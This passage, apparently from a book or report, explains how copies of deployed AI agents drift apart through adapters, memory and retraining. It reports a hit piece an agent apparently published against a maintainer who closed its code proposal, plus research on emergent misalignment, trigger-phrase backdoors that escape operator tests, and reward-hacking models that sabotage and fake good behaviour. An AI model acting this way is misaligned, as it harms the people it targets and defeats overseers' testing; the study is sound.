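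The trained model gave misaligned answers to eight selected questions about 20% of the time, for example recommending harmful acts or saying that AI should enslave humans. The original GPT-4o gave none. The rate was about 6% on a broader set of questions fixed in advance, so the size of the effect depends heavily on the questions asked. Betley and colleagues called the effect *emergent misalignment*.

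They also trained a version on the same insecure code but changed the requests so that the user said it was needed for a computer security class. This version did not become misaligned, so the code alone doesn't explain the effect. Plausibly, training on unexplained sabotage makes the model more likely to act like a malicious assistant in general, whereas the class provides an innocent reason for the same code.

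In another version, the model was trained to write insecure code only when the prompt contained a particular trigger phrase. After training, it gave misaligned answers when the phrase was present and hardly ever otherwise. An operator who tested such an adapter without knowing the phrase would probably approve it, for the same reason that the retailer's test questions missed the recall number.

Later work found that the effect needs neither code nor a large adapter. Turner, Soligo and colleagues (*Model Organisms for Emergent Misalignment*, 2025) produced it by training models on bad medical advice, risky financial advice and dangerous sports tips, and up to 40% of the resulting answers were misaligned. They also produced it with a single rank-1 adapter, which would have 8,192 numbers on the 4096 by 4096 matrix above.

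Betley and colleagues' 2026 article in *Nature* reports misaligned answers in as many as 50% of cases, depending on the model. In *Emergent Misalignment is Easy, Narrow Misalignment is Hard* (2026), Soligo, Turner and colleagues asked why the model doesn't learn to give bad advice only on the topic it was trained on. They found that it can, but only when training penalises changes to its behaviour elsewhere. Without the penalty, training settles on a general change in behaviour, which fits the examples more efficiently and is more stable.

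The researchers in all of these experiments chose examples because they were harmful. A company training a customer-service adapter wouldn't do that on purpose, but it could use harmful examples by accident. MacDiarmid and colleagues (2025) studied a model that learned to cheat on coding tasks from Anthropic's real training. Once it cheated regularly, it also became more likely to sabotage work and fake good behaviour. Telling the model during training that cheating was acceptable in these tasks prevented most of this spread, much as presenting insecure code as material for a security class did.

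For the retailer, the risk would come from transcripts of staff who met their targets by misleading customers about their rights. An adapter trained on those transcripts might pass every test about refunds and still change how the instance behaves on other subjects, so the retailer would also need to test the instance outside its role.

### The agent that may have rewritten its own personality

In the examples so far, the operator set the configuration, but OpenClaw lets the agent change it by default. The *SOUL.md template* for its personality file encourages the agent to update the file as it learns who it is, and instructs it to tell the user when it does. In February 2026, an OpenClaw agent called MJ Rathbun published an attack on a software maintainer, and it is still unclear how much of its personality file the agent had written itself.

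Longterm Wiki dates the agent's account on the code-hosting site GitHub to 31 January. On 10 February, the agent proposed a change to matplotlib, a Python charting library, with measurements showing a 36% speedup. Scott Shambaugh, a matplotlib maintainer, closed the proposal because the maintainers had reserved the task for new human contributors. The agent replied with a link to a blog post that accused him of gatekeeping and prejudice, and later published an apology. Willison (2026), in *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me*, thought the accusatory post looked like something an OpenClaw agent might write on its own, but noted that an owner could easily have prompted it.

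Most of what is known about the agent's setup comes from its operator, who contacted Shambaugh anonymously. Shambaugh reprints much of the operator's statement in *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me*, on his blog, The Shamblog. The operator claims to have left the agent largely alone, sending it replies of five to ten words, and to have neither ordered the attack nor read it before it was published. The statement includes the sentence "I did tell it what to say or how to respond", but the operator probably left out a "not", since the surrounding sentences are denials. The operator also claims to have switched between models from several companies, which would mean that the agent's weights changed too.

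The operator also published a personality file. It describes the agent as a "scientific programming God" and includes the lines "Don't stand down" and "Champion Free Speech". The only real rule in it is not to be an asshole or leak private information. The agent's blog had a matching version without the last few lines, but this is weak confirmation because the operator could also upload to that blog.

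Even if the file is genuine, it is unclear how much of it a person wrote. In a part of the statement quoted on Hacker News, the operator said they could not tell which model had introduced or changed "Don't stand down" and "Champion Free Speech", and assumed that the files had drifted after the agent joined Moltbook. Shambaugh points to spelling mistakes such as "Your a scientific programming God!" as signs of a human author. He thinks other lines resemble AI writing, which would fit with the agent having edited the file.

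Several of those other lines closely match a prompt in OpenClaw's *SOUL.md personality guide*. Owners can paste in the prompt to have the agent rewrite its own file, adding strong opinions, mandatory brevity and well-placed swearing, and removing any rule that sounds corporate. If the prompt was already in circulation by early February, the operator could have produced much of the file with one message, without any gradual drift. The lines about God, standing down and free speech have no counterpart in the prompt.

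Shambaugh gives a 75% chance that the agent wrote and published the attack without direction, 20% that the operator directed or approved it, and 5% that a human was pretending to be an agent. In the first case, he thinks the operator probably wrote several lines of the file and the agent edited it further. The timing somewhat supports him, because the code proposal, the attack and the apology all fell within 59 hours of continuous activity, and the posts came too quickly for a person to have researched and written them by hand. But the timing is equally consistent with the operator having ordered the attack in a one-line message. The odds are Shambaugh's own estimates, and he was the target of the attack and did not have the agent's logs.

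A dated history of SOUL.md, together with the session logs, could have shown who added each line and when. OpenClaw recommends keeping the agent's files under version control, which records such a history. Slashdot's *Hit Piece-Writing AI Deleted. But Is This a Warning About AI-Generated Harassment?* (2026) reported that the operator was deleting the agent's virtual machine, so outsiders may never be able to check.

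An operator's configuration file works as an unusually influential kind of memory once the agent edits it. OpenClaw recommends that an agent read a daily log note at the start of sessions for two days, but the harness loads a new line in SOUL.md in every session until someone removes it. If that line makes the agent more combative, the arguments that follow could prompt further edits in the same direction.

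A researcher could test this by starting several copies from the same files, letting half of them edit SOUL.md, and comparing the two halves after a few weeks. Wilson and colleagues suggest a study like this as future work.

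## Experience kept in memory

An OpenClaw agent can rewrite its own personality file, but most agents change through their memory. In Du's equations, memory affects an action only through the text that the harness fetches for the current task. If two instances with the same weights and instructions start a session with the same message, any difference in how likely they are to take a given action must come from that text.

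Two memories can therefore differ in thousands of entries without affecting a particular reply. Suppose the harness fetches the same text for both instances on 70% of the retailer's test questions. The distance between the instances is 0 on those questions and at most 1 on the others, so their average divergence can't exceed 0.30.

### The loop from one task to the next

An instance first acts, for example by offering a refund. Two identical copies can already act differently at this step, through random sampling or because they serve different customers. The instance then receives feedback, such as a rating or an error message. Two instances that make the same offer can get different ratings.

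Next, the instance writes a record. *From Storage to Experience* (Luo, Tian et al., 2026) sorts such records by how far they are from the original events. An agent can store a *trajectory*, the full sequence of observations and actions in one task. It can store a *reflection*, a critique or correction of one trajectory. Or it can compare many similar trajectories and extract a general rule that takes up far less space than they do.

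What an agent stores can greatly affect how well it performs. In *How Memory Management Impacts LLM Agents*, Xiong, Lin and colleagues (2025) tested an agent that answers clinicians' questions about health records. It always used GPT-4o-mini and started with the same 100 records in memory. It answered 13% of questions correctly when it stored every task it completed, 17% when it stored nothing new, and 39% when it stored only answers that matched the known correct ones. A driving agent showed the same pattern, with success rates of 32%, 41% and 51%. The choice made little difference for an agent that classifies network attacks, with all results between 60% and 63%.

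Many agents later compress their records, usually by having the model summarise them. The summary is also model output, so two copies could derive different rules from identical logs.

When a new task arrives, the harness searches the memory, often for records of similar tasks, and adds one or more to the context. The agent then acts, and the loop starts again. Xiong and colleagues' driving agent retrieved one record, the network agent three and the health-records agent four. The more the new task resembled the one in a retrieved record, the more the agent's output resembled the recorded output. The researchers call this *experience-following*.

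### Two instances over three days

On the first morning, the retailer's instances 17 and 62 both receive the message about the broken kettle, and the two are equally likely to give any particular response. Instance 17 happens to offer a replacement, and the customer thanks it. Instance 62 happens to offer a refund, and its angry customer calms down and gives it five stars. Both write the case down. That evening, after more cases, each instance condenses its cases into a rule. Instance 17's rule favours replacements for damaged goods, and instance 62's favours refunds.

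On the second day, a customer reports a cracked toaster. Instance 62's harness fetches the new rule and the most similar old cases, most of which ended in refunds. The instance offers a refund, gets another good rating and writes another refund record. Because it now rarely offers replacements, it gets little evidence about how its customers would rate them. From this point on, the two instances could continue to diverge even if they received the same messages.

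On the second evening, instance 62 summarises its memory again and drops the condition that the goods were damaged. The next day, it refunds a customer whose parcel is late but undamaged, and records the case in its memory as another success.

If the retailer tests a copy of each instance every evening with the original kettle message, it might get these results (the figures are invented, and the first row is the earlier example):

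| Evening | Instance 17: refund / replacement / hand over | Instance 62: refund / replacement / hand over | Divergence |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 20% / 65% / 15% | 45% / 40% / 15% | 0.25 |
| Second | 15% / 75% / 10% | 60% / 30% / 10% | 0.45 |
| Third | 10% / 80% / 10% | 75% / 15% / 10% | 0.65 |

### Why early differences last

A simple model shows how much a single early case can matter. Suppose an instance starts with two records, one refund and one replacement. For each new complaint, the harness fetches one record at random, the instance copies its outcome, and the harness stores the new case. With *R* refund records and *S* replacement records, the probability of a refund is

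*P*(refund) = *R* / (*R* + *S*)

Mathematicians call this process *Pólya's urn*. The share of refunds eventually settles at a value that is equally likely to be anywhere between 0% and 100%. Two copies that start with the same two records end up 33 percentage points apart on average, even if their customers are identical.

The expected long-run share of refunds is two thirds if the first case ends in a refund and one third if it ends in a replacement, a difference of 33 percentage points. Once an instance has 100 records, split evenly between refunds and replacements, one different outcome changes the expected share by only about one point. An operator could therefore make copies more alike by giving them all plenty of reviewed cases before they start work.

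In this model, an early difference lasts but doesn't grow on average. It grows if the instance instead fetches three records and follows the majority. If a share *p* of a large memory consists of refunds, the probability of a refund is then *p*³ + 3*p*²(1 − *p*). With *p* = 0.6 this is about 0.65, so new records contain a larger share of refunds than old ones, and the share keeps rising. A share that starts below half keeps falling.

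Real agents also have instructions and trained habits, which pull all copies toward the same answers. *mini-psych-agent* (2026) tested LLM agents on decision tasks from psychology and found that memory made them more likely than humans to repeat their earlier decisions, as the urn model assumes. But the overall effect of memory went in the same direction in all five runs, and differences between runs accounted for only about 2% of its variance. This suggests that copies share much of the drift that memory causes, at least when they all face the same tasks.

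### Swapping memories between agents

*Reproducible Social Structure Emerges From Free-Form Interaction Among LLM Agents* (Alisch, Murthy and colleagues, 2026) tests how much of an agent's behaviour depends on its memory. The researchers built a closed social network for fifty agents, with a public feed, private messages and group workspaces. All the agents ran on Qwen3.5-122B-A10B. Each had a fixed persona and wrote its own memory, and none had a task.

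The researchers ran this world ten times with the same personas, schedules and empty memories, but without fixing the random numbers. Any differences between the worlds therefore came from sampling and its effects on the timing of the agents' turns. At eleven checkpoints over 65 hours, they saved each agent's persona, memory and conversation history and tested a copy of the agent outside the world, so the tests couldn't influence what happened in it.

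Of 37 measures, 32 were stable across the ten worlds, and some pairs of agents formed lasting contacts in more than one world. But these measures describe whole worlds, and a measure counted as stable if its standard deviation was less than 71% of its average. Ten copies of one agent could have come to behave quite differently without changing these results much.

For the memory swaps, Alisch and colleagues ran a separate world that included a 51st agent with a strongly authoritarian persona. They gave this agent's memory to twenty ordinary agents that kept their own personas. They also combined the authoritarian persona with the memories of those twenty agents. They tested each combination on 40 tasks, which produced 105 measures of behaviour. The table shows the average distance from the centre of the ordinary agents' results, on a scale where the authoritarian agent's most distant result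 is 1.

| Persona | Memory | Distance |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | Ordinary | 0.187 |
| Authoritarian | Ordinary | 0.567 |
| Ordinary | Authoritarian | 0.604 |
| Authoritarian | Authoritarian | 0.898 |

According to the paper, both swaps move the recipient about 60% of the way to its donor. The memory swap covers 59% of the distance and the persona swap 53%, counting from the ordinary agents' own 0.187. The memory swap had the larger effect in 15 of the 20 pairs, but its average advantage is small.

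All twenty pairs used the same authoritarian donor, world and model, so a different donor's persona could well matter more than its memory. The donor's memory also reflects its persona, because the donor wrote it. Putting pages of authoritarian notes into an ordinary agent's context may work much like giving it a second persona. The retailer's instances all write their notes under the same persona, so swapping their memories could have a much smaller effect. Swapping memories between copies of the same agent from two of the ten worlds would test this more directly.

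Alisch and colleagues also swapped agents' memories together with their conversation histories and let the world continue. The authoritarian agent had stopped posting by then. An ordinary agent that received its memory and history took no actions on the platforms for 24 hours, compared with 49 actions when it was left unchanged. In another swap, the agent Jacquelynn received the memory and history of the agent Leonard. Jacquelynn sent 1,148 directed messages instead of 53, and 37% of the 1,148 went to Leonard's regular contacts.

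Across four such swaps, agents moved 93% of the way to their donor's mix of public posts and private messages. In two swaps of personas alone, they moved 13% of the way, although both kinds of swap moved the number of actions 54% of the way to the donor's. These results don't isolate the effect of memory, since an agent with a long silent history in its context may just continue the pattern. They also come from only six recipients in one world.

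### Opinions that change during a session

Conversation history can influence even an agent without lasting memory. In *Accumulating Context Changes the Beliefs of Language Models* (Geng, Chen and colleagues, 2025), researchers asked models a set of questions, gave them something to discuss or read, and asked the same questions again. They measured stated beliefs by having the models choose between two positions, and actions by giving them a task and a set of tools, where each choice of tool implied a position.

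In the debates, two models argued for ten rounds about moral dilemmas or about requests that one had refused and the other accepted. In the reading condition, a model read up to 80,000 words by or about political and historical figures and answered 51 questions on political issues. The table shows the percentage of positions that changed.

| Model | Debate: stated | Debate: actions | Reading: stated | Reading: actions |
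|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 54.7 | 40.6 | 13.5 | 10.1 |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 24.9 | 40.0 | 18.4 | 17.8 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 24.4 | 17.8 | 6.7 | 15.6 |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 44.4 | 23.9 | 12.2 | 9.1 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | not tested | not tested | 13.0 | 25.6 |
| Grok 4 | not tested | not tested | 27.2 | 23.3 |

Stated beliefs and actions changed by different amounts, so asking an instance for its opinion is a poor substitute for watching what it does. Also, when one model tried to persuade another, stated beliefs changed mostly in the early rounds, while actions kept changing as the conversation went on. A short test conversation could therefore miss much of the change in actions.

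The changes after reading don't seem to depend on a few persuasive passages. In a smaller test with ten questions, Geng and colleagues blanked out the 200 sentences most closely related to each question, and Grok 4 still changed 90% of its answers after reading conservative texts. The researchers suggest that a text's overall framing matters more than its specific facts.

Some of the smaller changes in the table may be due to random sampling alone. Geng and colleagues measured the changes immediately afterward and did not test how long they last. In a deployed instance, how long a change lasts depends largely on what the instance writes down, since a note such as "customers are usually right about damage" can carry the new opinion into later sessions.

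### Losing information

Copies can also diverge by losing information, even if they have handled the same customers. If instance 17's summary leaves out the 30-day limit on refunds and instance 62's leaves out the exception for sale items, they will make different mistakes.

Zhu, Ro and colleagues (2026), in *Your Agents Are Aging Too*, built a benchmark called AgingBench to measure such losses in agents whose weights don't change. It covers six kinds of work, ten memory systems and six models, with more than 400 runs of 50 to 200 sessions. The researchers planted facts in generated conversations, so they could check every answer against a key. They distinguish four problems:

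- *Compression*: the agent drops a fact when it writes or rewrites its memory.
- *Interference*: the fact is still in memory, but similar entries crowd it out.
- *Revision*: a value has changed, but the agent answers with an old one.
- *Maintenance*: an operation on the agent, such as replacing the model that manages its memory, removes facts it had kept.

The table shows results for four memory systems with the model GPT-6 Luna after 50 sessions. The compression column shows the share of facts missing from memory. The interference column shows the drop in accuracy on facts still in memory, and the revision column shows the share of changed values for which the agent gave an old value.

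| Memory system | Compression | Interference | Revision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keeps the raw conversations and searches them | 0.00 | 0.37 | 0.54 |
| Keeps a running summary | 0.56 | 0.21 | 0.13 |
| Consolidates its entries | 0.97 | 0.17 | 0.04 |
| Lets the model manage its own notes | 0.09 | 0.03 | 0.06 |

Notes managed by the model did best here, but the same system lost 76% of its facts when it used the older GPT-4o-mini. Replacing the model partway through could increase or decrease the loss in systems that rewrite their memories, but it barely affected systems that search stored records. A provider's model update can therefore affect what an instance still has in memory weeks later.

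An operator may not notice these losses, because the agent's behaviour can look fine while it recalls facts less accurately. As the system that kept raw conversations became less accurate, it rarely declined to answer and increasingly gave a value that belonged to someone else. Zhu and colleagues note that their prompt asked only for a value, which discouraged the agent from admitting ignorance. But when they asked for full pieces of work, such as an email that depended on a remembered detail, most of the failed replies still looked complete. All of these replies could pass a test of manners and policy compliance.

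AgingBench measures accuracy and does not compare copies with each other, but a rough calculation shows how loss could affect divergence. If two copies start with the same facts and each loses a share *q* of them independently, the chance that a given fact survives in exactly one copy is

2*q*(1 − *q*)

The copies differ on about 49% of the facts with the running summary (*q* = 0.56), but on only 6% with the consolidating memory (*q* = 0.97), because both copies have lost nearly everything. Heavy forgetting can make copies more alike while making all of them worse. In practice, the losses probably aren't independent, since the same model is likely to drop the same kinds of detail, and this would reduce the differences further.

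Rewriting can also distort a fact without deleting it. *Governing Evolving Memory in LLM Agents* (2026) describes how repeated summaries can turn a mild preference into a strong one, until the agent acts against what the user wanted. *Memory Is a Derivation* (2026) found that rewriting often changed the recorded time of an event or turned a plan into a past event. Giving three models a distorted memory instead of a correct one raised their failure rates by 84 to 93 percentage points, nearly as much as removing the memory, which raised them by 93 to 99.5 points on questions that needed it.

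These errors can build up because each summary starts from the previous one. In one test in *Useful Memories Become Faulty When Continuously Updated by LLMs* (2026), an agent that repeatedly rewrote its memory reached 43.2% accuracy, compared with 50.0% for one that only added entries and 76.6% for one that kept its raw records. Keeping everything isn't always best, as the health-records agent showed, but an operator who has the originals can check a summary against them.

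Zhu and colleagues find the cause of a wrong answer by asking the agent the same question again and varying the information they give it. If the agent answers correctly when given the relevant entry from its own memory, its search had failed to find that entry. If it answers correctly only when given the original conversation, it lost the information when writing its memory. If it still answers incorrectly, the problem is in how the model uses the information. *Can Agent Memory Systems Track Evolving State?* (2026) studies cases of this last kind, in which the current fact is in the context but the agent acts on an outdated version.

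The retailer could use a similar method to tell whether instance 62 changed because it lost information or because it gained some. If instance 62 behaves normally again once it is given the full refund policy, it had probably lost part of the policy. If it behaves normally again only after the retailer removes its refund cases, the cause is something it gained.

### What a reset undoes

Emptying the memory and starting a new session can return an instance to its starting state, but this also removes everything useful it had learned. Restoring a saved copy of the memory undoes only what happened after the save. If the retailer restores the memories of instances 17 and 62 saved on the first evening, their divergence falls from 0.65 to only 0.25, because they had already drifted apart by then.

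Deleting one bad rule is less reliable. Wang, Panaganti and Zhou (2026), in *More Memory, Worse Agents*, describe a process they call *error reproduction*:

stored rule → actions → records of those actions → new rule

If the retailer deletes instance 62's refund rule on the third evening, the memory still contains records of dozens of refunds that the instance gave under the rule, along with their good ratings. The next summary of those cases could easily produce the rule again.

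Wang and colleagues found that earlier and later rules were associated in a way that fits this process, though this doesn't prove that one caused the other. Their remedy is to keep the records of what happened but write new guidance for each task and discard it afterward. With the model Llama-4-Scout, an agent using this method succeeded on 54.7% of a set of household tasks, compared with 42.7% for an agent that stored rules. In one of the nine comparisons, however, an agent that stored both records and rules did slightly better. Old mistakes can still influence new guidance through the records.

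A fact that a user wants deleted is difficult to remove completely because, according to *Always-On Agents* (2026), it may also exist in logs, summaries, search indexes, cached prompts and stored skills. To find every copy, the system needs a record of which entries came from which source, and summarising often destroys that record. *Safety in Self-Evolving Agents* (2026) therefore recommends checking copies, summaries and derived rules separately.

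If the system keeps track of sources, deleting everything derived from a source can remove a lot of good material. *A Survey on Long-Term Memory Security in LLM Agents* (2026) describes an experiment in which deleting 1% of conversation turns erased 73.0% of the derived memories when each memory summarised a whole session, and 3.8% when each covered only four turns.

Undoing a mistaken update also requires the earlier version. *MoM* (2026) tested 140 cases in which an agent recorded an object's location, replaced it with a wrong one, and later learned that the change had been a mistake. A system that kept old versions recovered the right location every time, and the same system without them never did. Another system, Graphiti, kept the old location but also failed every time, because it had marked that location as invalid and had no operation for making it valid again.

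Even after a full memory reset, instance 62 can bring its old refunds back into its context when it looks up orders in the database. If it treats those refunds as precedents, or if it keeps getting the angriest customers, it could learn the same habit again.

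## Experience written into weights and shared between copies

The retailer can empty instance 62's memory to undo most of what it has learned, because the lessons are text in a folder. If the retailer had trained the instance on its cases instead, the lessons would be stored in the weights the model uses for every reply, so emptying the folder would not remove the refund habit.

### Three ways to train on experience

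- *An adapter for each instance.* The operator regularly trains it on that instance's records and leaves the main weights common to all.
- *Continued training of all the weights.* Each instance trains its own full copy of the model on its own records. A hundred copies of Qwen3-Coder would take up 96 terabytes.
- *Central retraining.* The operator collects the records of all instances, trains one new model on them and gives it to the whole fleet.

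The first two methods tend to increase divergence, because each instance trains on different cases. Central retraining leaves every instance with the same weights, though their memories can still differ.

Central retraining is closest to what companies did in 2026. Developers regularly replace one version of a model with another, and *Subliminal Transfer of Unsafe Behaviors in AI Agent Distillation* (Dang, Xie and Younis, 2026) describes training a cheaper agent on a stronger agent's records as common. Training each instance separately was still mainly a research method. Codex, Anthropic's Managed Agents and OpenClaw keep an instance's experience in text and files, according to their developers. Agents can still improve without retraining. *Learning on the Job* (2026) found that the feedback they receive in ordinary work is enough for them to learn from.

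Training instance 62 on its own records would also reproduce its refund loop in the weights, where it is harder to see. *Reviewing Model Collapse and Countermeasures* (2026) describes how models get worse over several rounds of training on text that they or other models generated. Shao and colleagues found that self-training can weaken an agent's safety.

### Catastrophic forgetting

Adding a note to a folder doesn't change the other notes, but training on a new case changes weights that also encode older lessons. This can make the model lose some of what it learned earlier, which researchers call *catastrophic forgetting* when the loss is severe.

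A model with two weights is enough to show it. Suppose the model scores whether to give a refund:

score = *w*₁ × (goods damaged) + *w*₂ × (within 30 days)

Each bracket is 1 if true and 0 if false, and both weights start at 0. The first lesson is that damaged goods reported within 30 days qualify for a refund, so the score should be 1. Training raises both weights equally, to 0.5. The second lesson is that damaged goods reported after 30 days don't qualify, so the score should be 0. Only *w*₁ affects the score here, so training lowers it to 0 and leaves *w*₂ at 0.5.

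| | *w*₁ | *w*₂ | Damaged, in time (should be 1) | Damaged, too late (should be 0) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| After the first lesson | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 |
| After the second lesson | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |
| After training on both together | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

The second lesson halved the score learned from the first, even though one pair of weights satisfies both. Training found that pair only when it used both cases. Developers therefore often mix old examples into new training, a practice called *replay*. Replay requires operators to keep the old records.

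### LifeMem, a design with one adapter per agent

*Mitigating Identity Essentialism in LLM Agents with Longitudinal Life Trajectories* (Wang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) introduces LifeMem, a system that simulates survey respondents and gives each agent its own adapter. Agents given only a person's age, job and other background details tend to answer too much like everyone else in the same group. LifeMem is meant to make them differ as real people do.

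The researchers selected 100 people from Understanding Society, a British survey that has interviewed the same households about once a year since 2009. Each agent represented one person. It received that person's background and, over 15 rounds of the survey, the life events they reported. The researchers kept the test questions out of this material.

All 100 adapters started as copies of one untrained adapter of rank 8, which has no effect on the model. After each round, LifeMem does the following for every agent:

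1. It turns each new event into two training examples. One pairs the survey question with the person's answer. The other pairs a statement such as "You have never had trouble falling asleep" with the same statement in the first person.
2. It adds up to four of the agent's older events as replay.
3. It trains the agent's adapter, which takes 2.63 seconds on average with the model Llama-3.1-8B.
4. It also stores the new events as text. For each test question, it fetches the five most relevant ones and adds them to the context. An event's relevance score falls by about 10% per round, so an event from ten rounds ago counts about a third as much as an equally relevant new one.

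Training minimises

loss on new events + 0.5 × loss on replayed events + 0.01 × ‖Θ − Θ₀‖²

where Θ is the adapter's numbers and Θ₀ is their values before the round. The last term discourages large changes, which also protects older lessons.

The table shows how far the agents' answers were from the real people's, measured by *Kullback–Leibler divergence*, which is 0 when two distributions match and has no upper limit.

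| What the agents had | Llama-3.1-8B | Ministral-3-8B | Qwen3.5-9B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Background only | 7.15 | 6.83 | 5.32 |
| Background and life history in the context | 4.93 | 3.81 | 3.77 |
| LifeMem without adapters | 5.09 | 3.85 | 3.42 |
| LifeMem without fetched events | 4.76 | 2.44 | 3.28 |
| LifeMem | 3.45 | 1.97 | 2.69 |

The adapters and the fetched text each helped with all three models, and the two together worked best. But the measure is very sensitive to answers that no agent gives. If 10% of people choose an option and none of the agents do, it alone adds about 2.3 to the measure. Much of the improvement may therefore come from agents occasionally giving answers they had never given before.

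The comparison with the full life history is also uneven, because the researchers capped that history at about 12,000 characters, dropping the oldest events first, while the adapters had trained on every event. A model given the whole history might have closed some of the gap.

A second measure takes the chance that two members of the same group answer differently, and compares it between people and agents. With Llama, the gap was 38 percentage points when agents had only their background and 29 points with LifeMem, so even the agents with LifeMem were far from matching human variety.

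Wang and colleagues plotted the weights of the 100 adapters, which started close together and spread out over the 15 rounds. The agents' behaviour need not have diverged to the same degree. The adapters trained on real people's answers, and nothing an agent said affected its later training. Instance 62 would train on the results of its own decisions, so its adapter could reinforce its own habits, which LifeMem's adapters couldn't do. The paper doesn't compare results with and without replay, so it doesn't show how much forgetting replay prevented.

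### Inspecting and undoing a weight change

A LifeMem adapter for Llama-3.1-8B contains about 10 million numbers. Every training example can shift many of them, so no single number stores the event "lost her job in 2014". A person can read instance 62's refund rule in its memory folder, but not by opening its adapter.

*Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* (2026) compared a model's adapter with the directions that represent particular words inside the original model, and used this to identify traits the model had acquired. The method works for simple traits, such as a liking for an animal. A conditional rule, such as refunding anyone who quotes a certain recall number, would probably be much harder to find.

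A trained habit can also affect any reply, because the adapter is active on every message, whereas a note affects a reply only when the harness fetches it.

An operator can remove an adapter, which deletes everything it learned, or restore an earlier version, which deletes everything learned since. Removing the effect of one record is harder, because every later round of training started from weights that the record had influenced. To remove an event from LifeMem's third round, the operator would have to restore the adapter from the second round and repeat thirteen rounds without that event, which requires that the other records still exist. This would take about 34 seconds for one small adapter. For a centrally retrained model, it would mean repeating the whole training run.

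Deleting a person's records doesn't delete what the weights retain about that person. Wang and colleagues chose not to release their adapters because the adapters might have memorised information about the respondents.

### Sharing lessons as text

Pooling experience counteracts the divergence caused by training instances separately. The simplest way to pool it is a shared library where instances record useful methods for all of them to read. In *Learning on the Job*, the lessons one model had stored also helped agents running on a different model. *Federation over Text* (2026) proposes that agents exchange written insights instead of weights, which lets agents with different models and tasks take part.

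If instances 17 and 62 read the same rule on damaged goods, they are likely to handle the next broken kettle more alike. A wrong rule also reaches every instance that reads the library, but the retailer can find and delete it. Luo and colleagues list coordinating memory shared by many agents among the problems that still need a breakthrough.

### Retraining a fleet of robots on pooled records

*Learning from Fleet Experience* (2026) tested central retraining on up to 96 robots that shared one control model. People had trained the model with demonstrations and corrections before the experiment. During the experiment, the robots practised by themselves, and people only marked each attempt as a success or failure and reset the scene.

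The system stored recent successful attempts from all the robots. When a robot failed, it took up to three seconds of recording from shortly before the attempt ended and searched the stored successes for similar moments. It then trained the shared model more often on what the successful robots had done next, and sent updated versions to the fleet. One robot's failure could therefore give the whole fleet a model trained more on a solution that another robot had found.

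On a phone-packaging task with several stages, success rose from 79.2% to 98.3%, with failures falling from 25 to 2 in 120 trials of each version. The trials used two robots that had not contributed any training data, which shows that the improvement carried over to other machines, though two is a small sample. Across all five tasks, final success rates ranged from 93.3% to 99.2%, and larger fleets generally did better.

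These results come from conditions that favour pooling. All the robots on a task had the same goal, and a person could see whether the phone was in its box. The retailer has no comparable way to label a refund as right or wrong. Instance 62's refunds earned five stars, so a system that trained on every highly rated case would teach the other 99 instances to give money away.

### Averaging the changes

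Companies that don't want to hand over their records can train locally and share only the resulting changes in weights. This is *federated learning*. In the usual version, a central server averages the changes, weighting each by the number of cases behind it:

Δ = Σ *nᵢ*Δ*ᵢ* / Σ *nᵢ*

Suppose one instance trained on 300 cases, which changed a certain weight by +0.6, and another trained on 100 cases, which changed it by −0.2. The average is

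(300 × 0.6 + 100 × (−0.2)) / 400 = +0.4

The second instance's cases called for a lower weight, and it receives a higher one. If the cost of a wrong weight is the square of its distance from the best value, pooling has these effects:

| | Best change | Cost with no change | Cost with the average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instance with 300 cases | +0.6 | 0.36 | 0.04 |
| Instance with 100 cases | −0.2 | 0.04 | 0.36 |
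| Average over all 400 cases | | 0.28 | 0.12 |

The average loss falls by more than half, while the minority instance's loss becomes nine times as high. An operator who looked only at the fleet's average would call this a success. If the minority instance serves a country with different consumer law, it may now be giving customers wrong answers. A local adapter on top of the shared weights could subtract 0.6 again, but this would restore the divergence that pooling removed.

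Averaging adapters requires more care, because an adapter's effect is the product of two matrices, *B* and *A*. For two adapters of equal weight, the correct average is

½(*B*₁*A*₁ + *B*₂*A*₂)

Averaging the factors separately and then multiplying them gives

½(*B*₁ + *B*₂) × ½(*A*₁ + *A*₂) = ¼(*B*₁*A*₁ + *B*₁*A*₂ + *B*₂*A*₁ + *B*₂*A*₂)

The two middle terms combine one instance's *B* with the other's *A*, which were never trained together. If the matrices were single numbers, one instance might have *B*₁ = 2 and *A*₁ = 3, and the other *B*₂ = −2 and *A*₂ = −3. Each adapter adds 6, so their average should also add 6. But the two *B*s average to 0, as do the two *A*s, so the combined adapter adds nothing.

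The server can avoid this by multiplying each pair first and averaging the products, but the result may be much larger than any one adapter. The exact average of a hundred rank-8 adapters can have a rank as high as 800. Alternatively, all instances can keep the same fixed *A* and train only *B*. Multiplying the average *B* by *A* then gives the exact average of the adapters, but each instance can learn fewer kinds of change.

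### Traits that pass through unrelated data

A careful operator would remove instance 62's refund cases before pooling and keep only its routine work. But the instance's habit might still spread to the other instances through that work, an effect called *subliminal learning*.

Cloud, Le and colleagues reported subliminal learning in 2025 and published their results in *Nature* in 2026. *Reproducing and Evaluating the Generalizability of Subliminal Learning in Open-Weight Models* (van der Weijden, Brack and Báez Santamaría, 2026) describes the method. Researchers give a "teacher" model a trait, for example by telling it that it loves owls, and have it continue lists of random numbers. They discard anything that refers to the trait and train a "student", a fresh copy of the same model, on the remaining numbers. When asked for its favourite animal, the student often names the owl more frequently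 than a student trained on numbers from an ordinary copy.

Van der Weijden and colleagues confirmed the effect and found that it varies a lot. With the model Qwen2.5-7B, a student trained on numbers from a teacher that preferred Donald Trump named him in about 78% of answers about politicians, compared with 0.06% for the control. For some animals the effect was reversed, and Ministral-8B showed almost none. In a check on the panda data, a simple classifier could hardly distinguish the teacher's numbers from the control's, so reading the data wouldn't have revealed the preference.

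A short calculation shows why a shared starting point matters. Let θ be the student's weights and θ + δ the teacher's, where δ is the small change that gave the teacher its trait. The teacher's outputs then differ from the student's by about *J*δ, where the matrix *J* holds the effect of each weight on each output. If training reduces the squared difference between the outputs, a small step of size η changes the student's weights by

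*s* = η*J*ᵀ*J*δ

and the overlap between this step and the teacher's change is

δ · *s* = η‖*J*δ‖² ≥ 0

So to this approximation, a step never moves the student away from the teacher's change, whatever the data is about, and moves the student towards it whenever the trait affects the outputs at all. The result doesn't determine how far the student moves. It also depends on both models having nearly the same *J*, which models with different weights usually don't.

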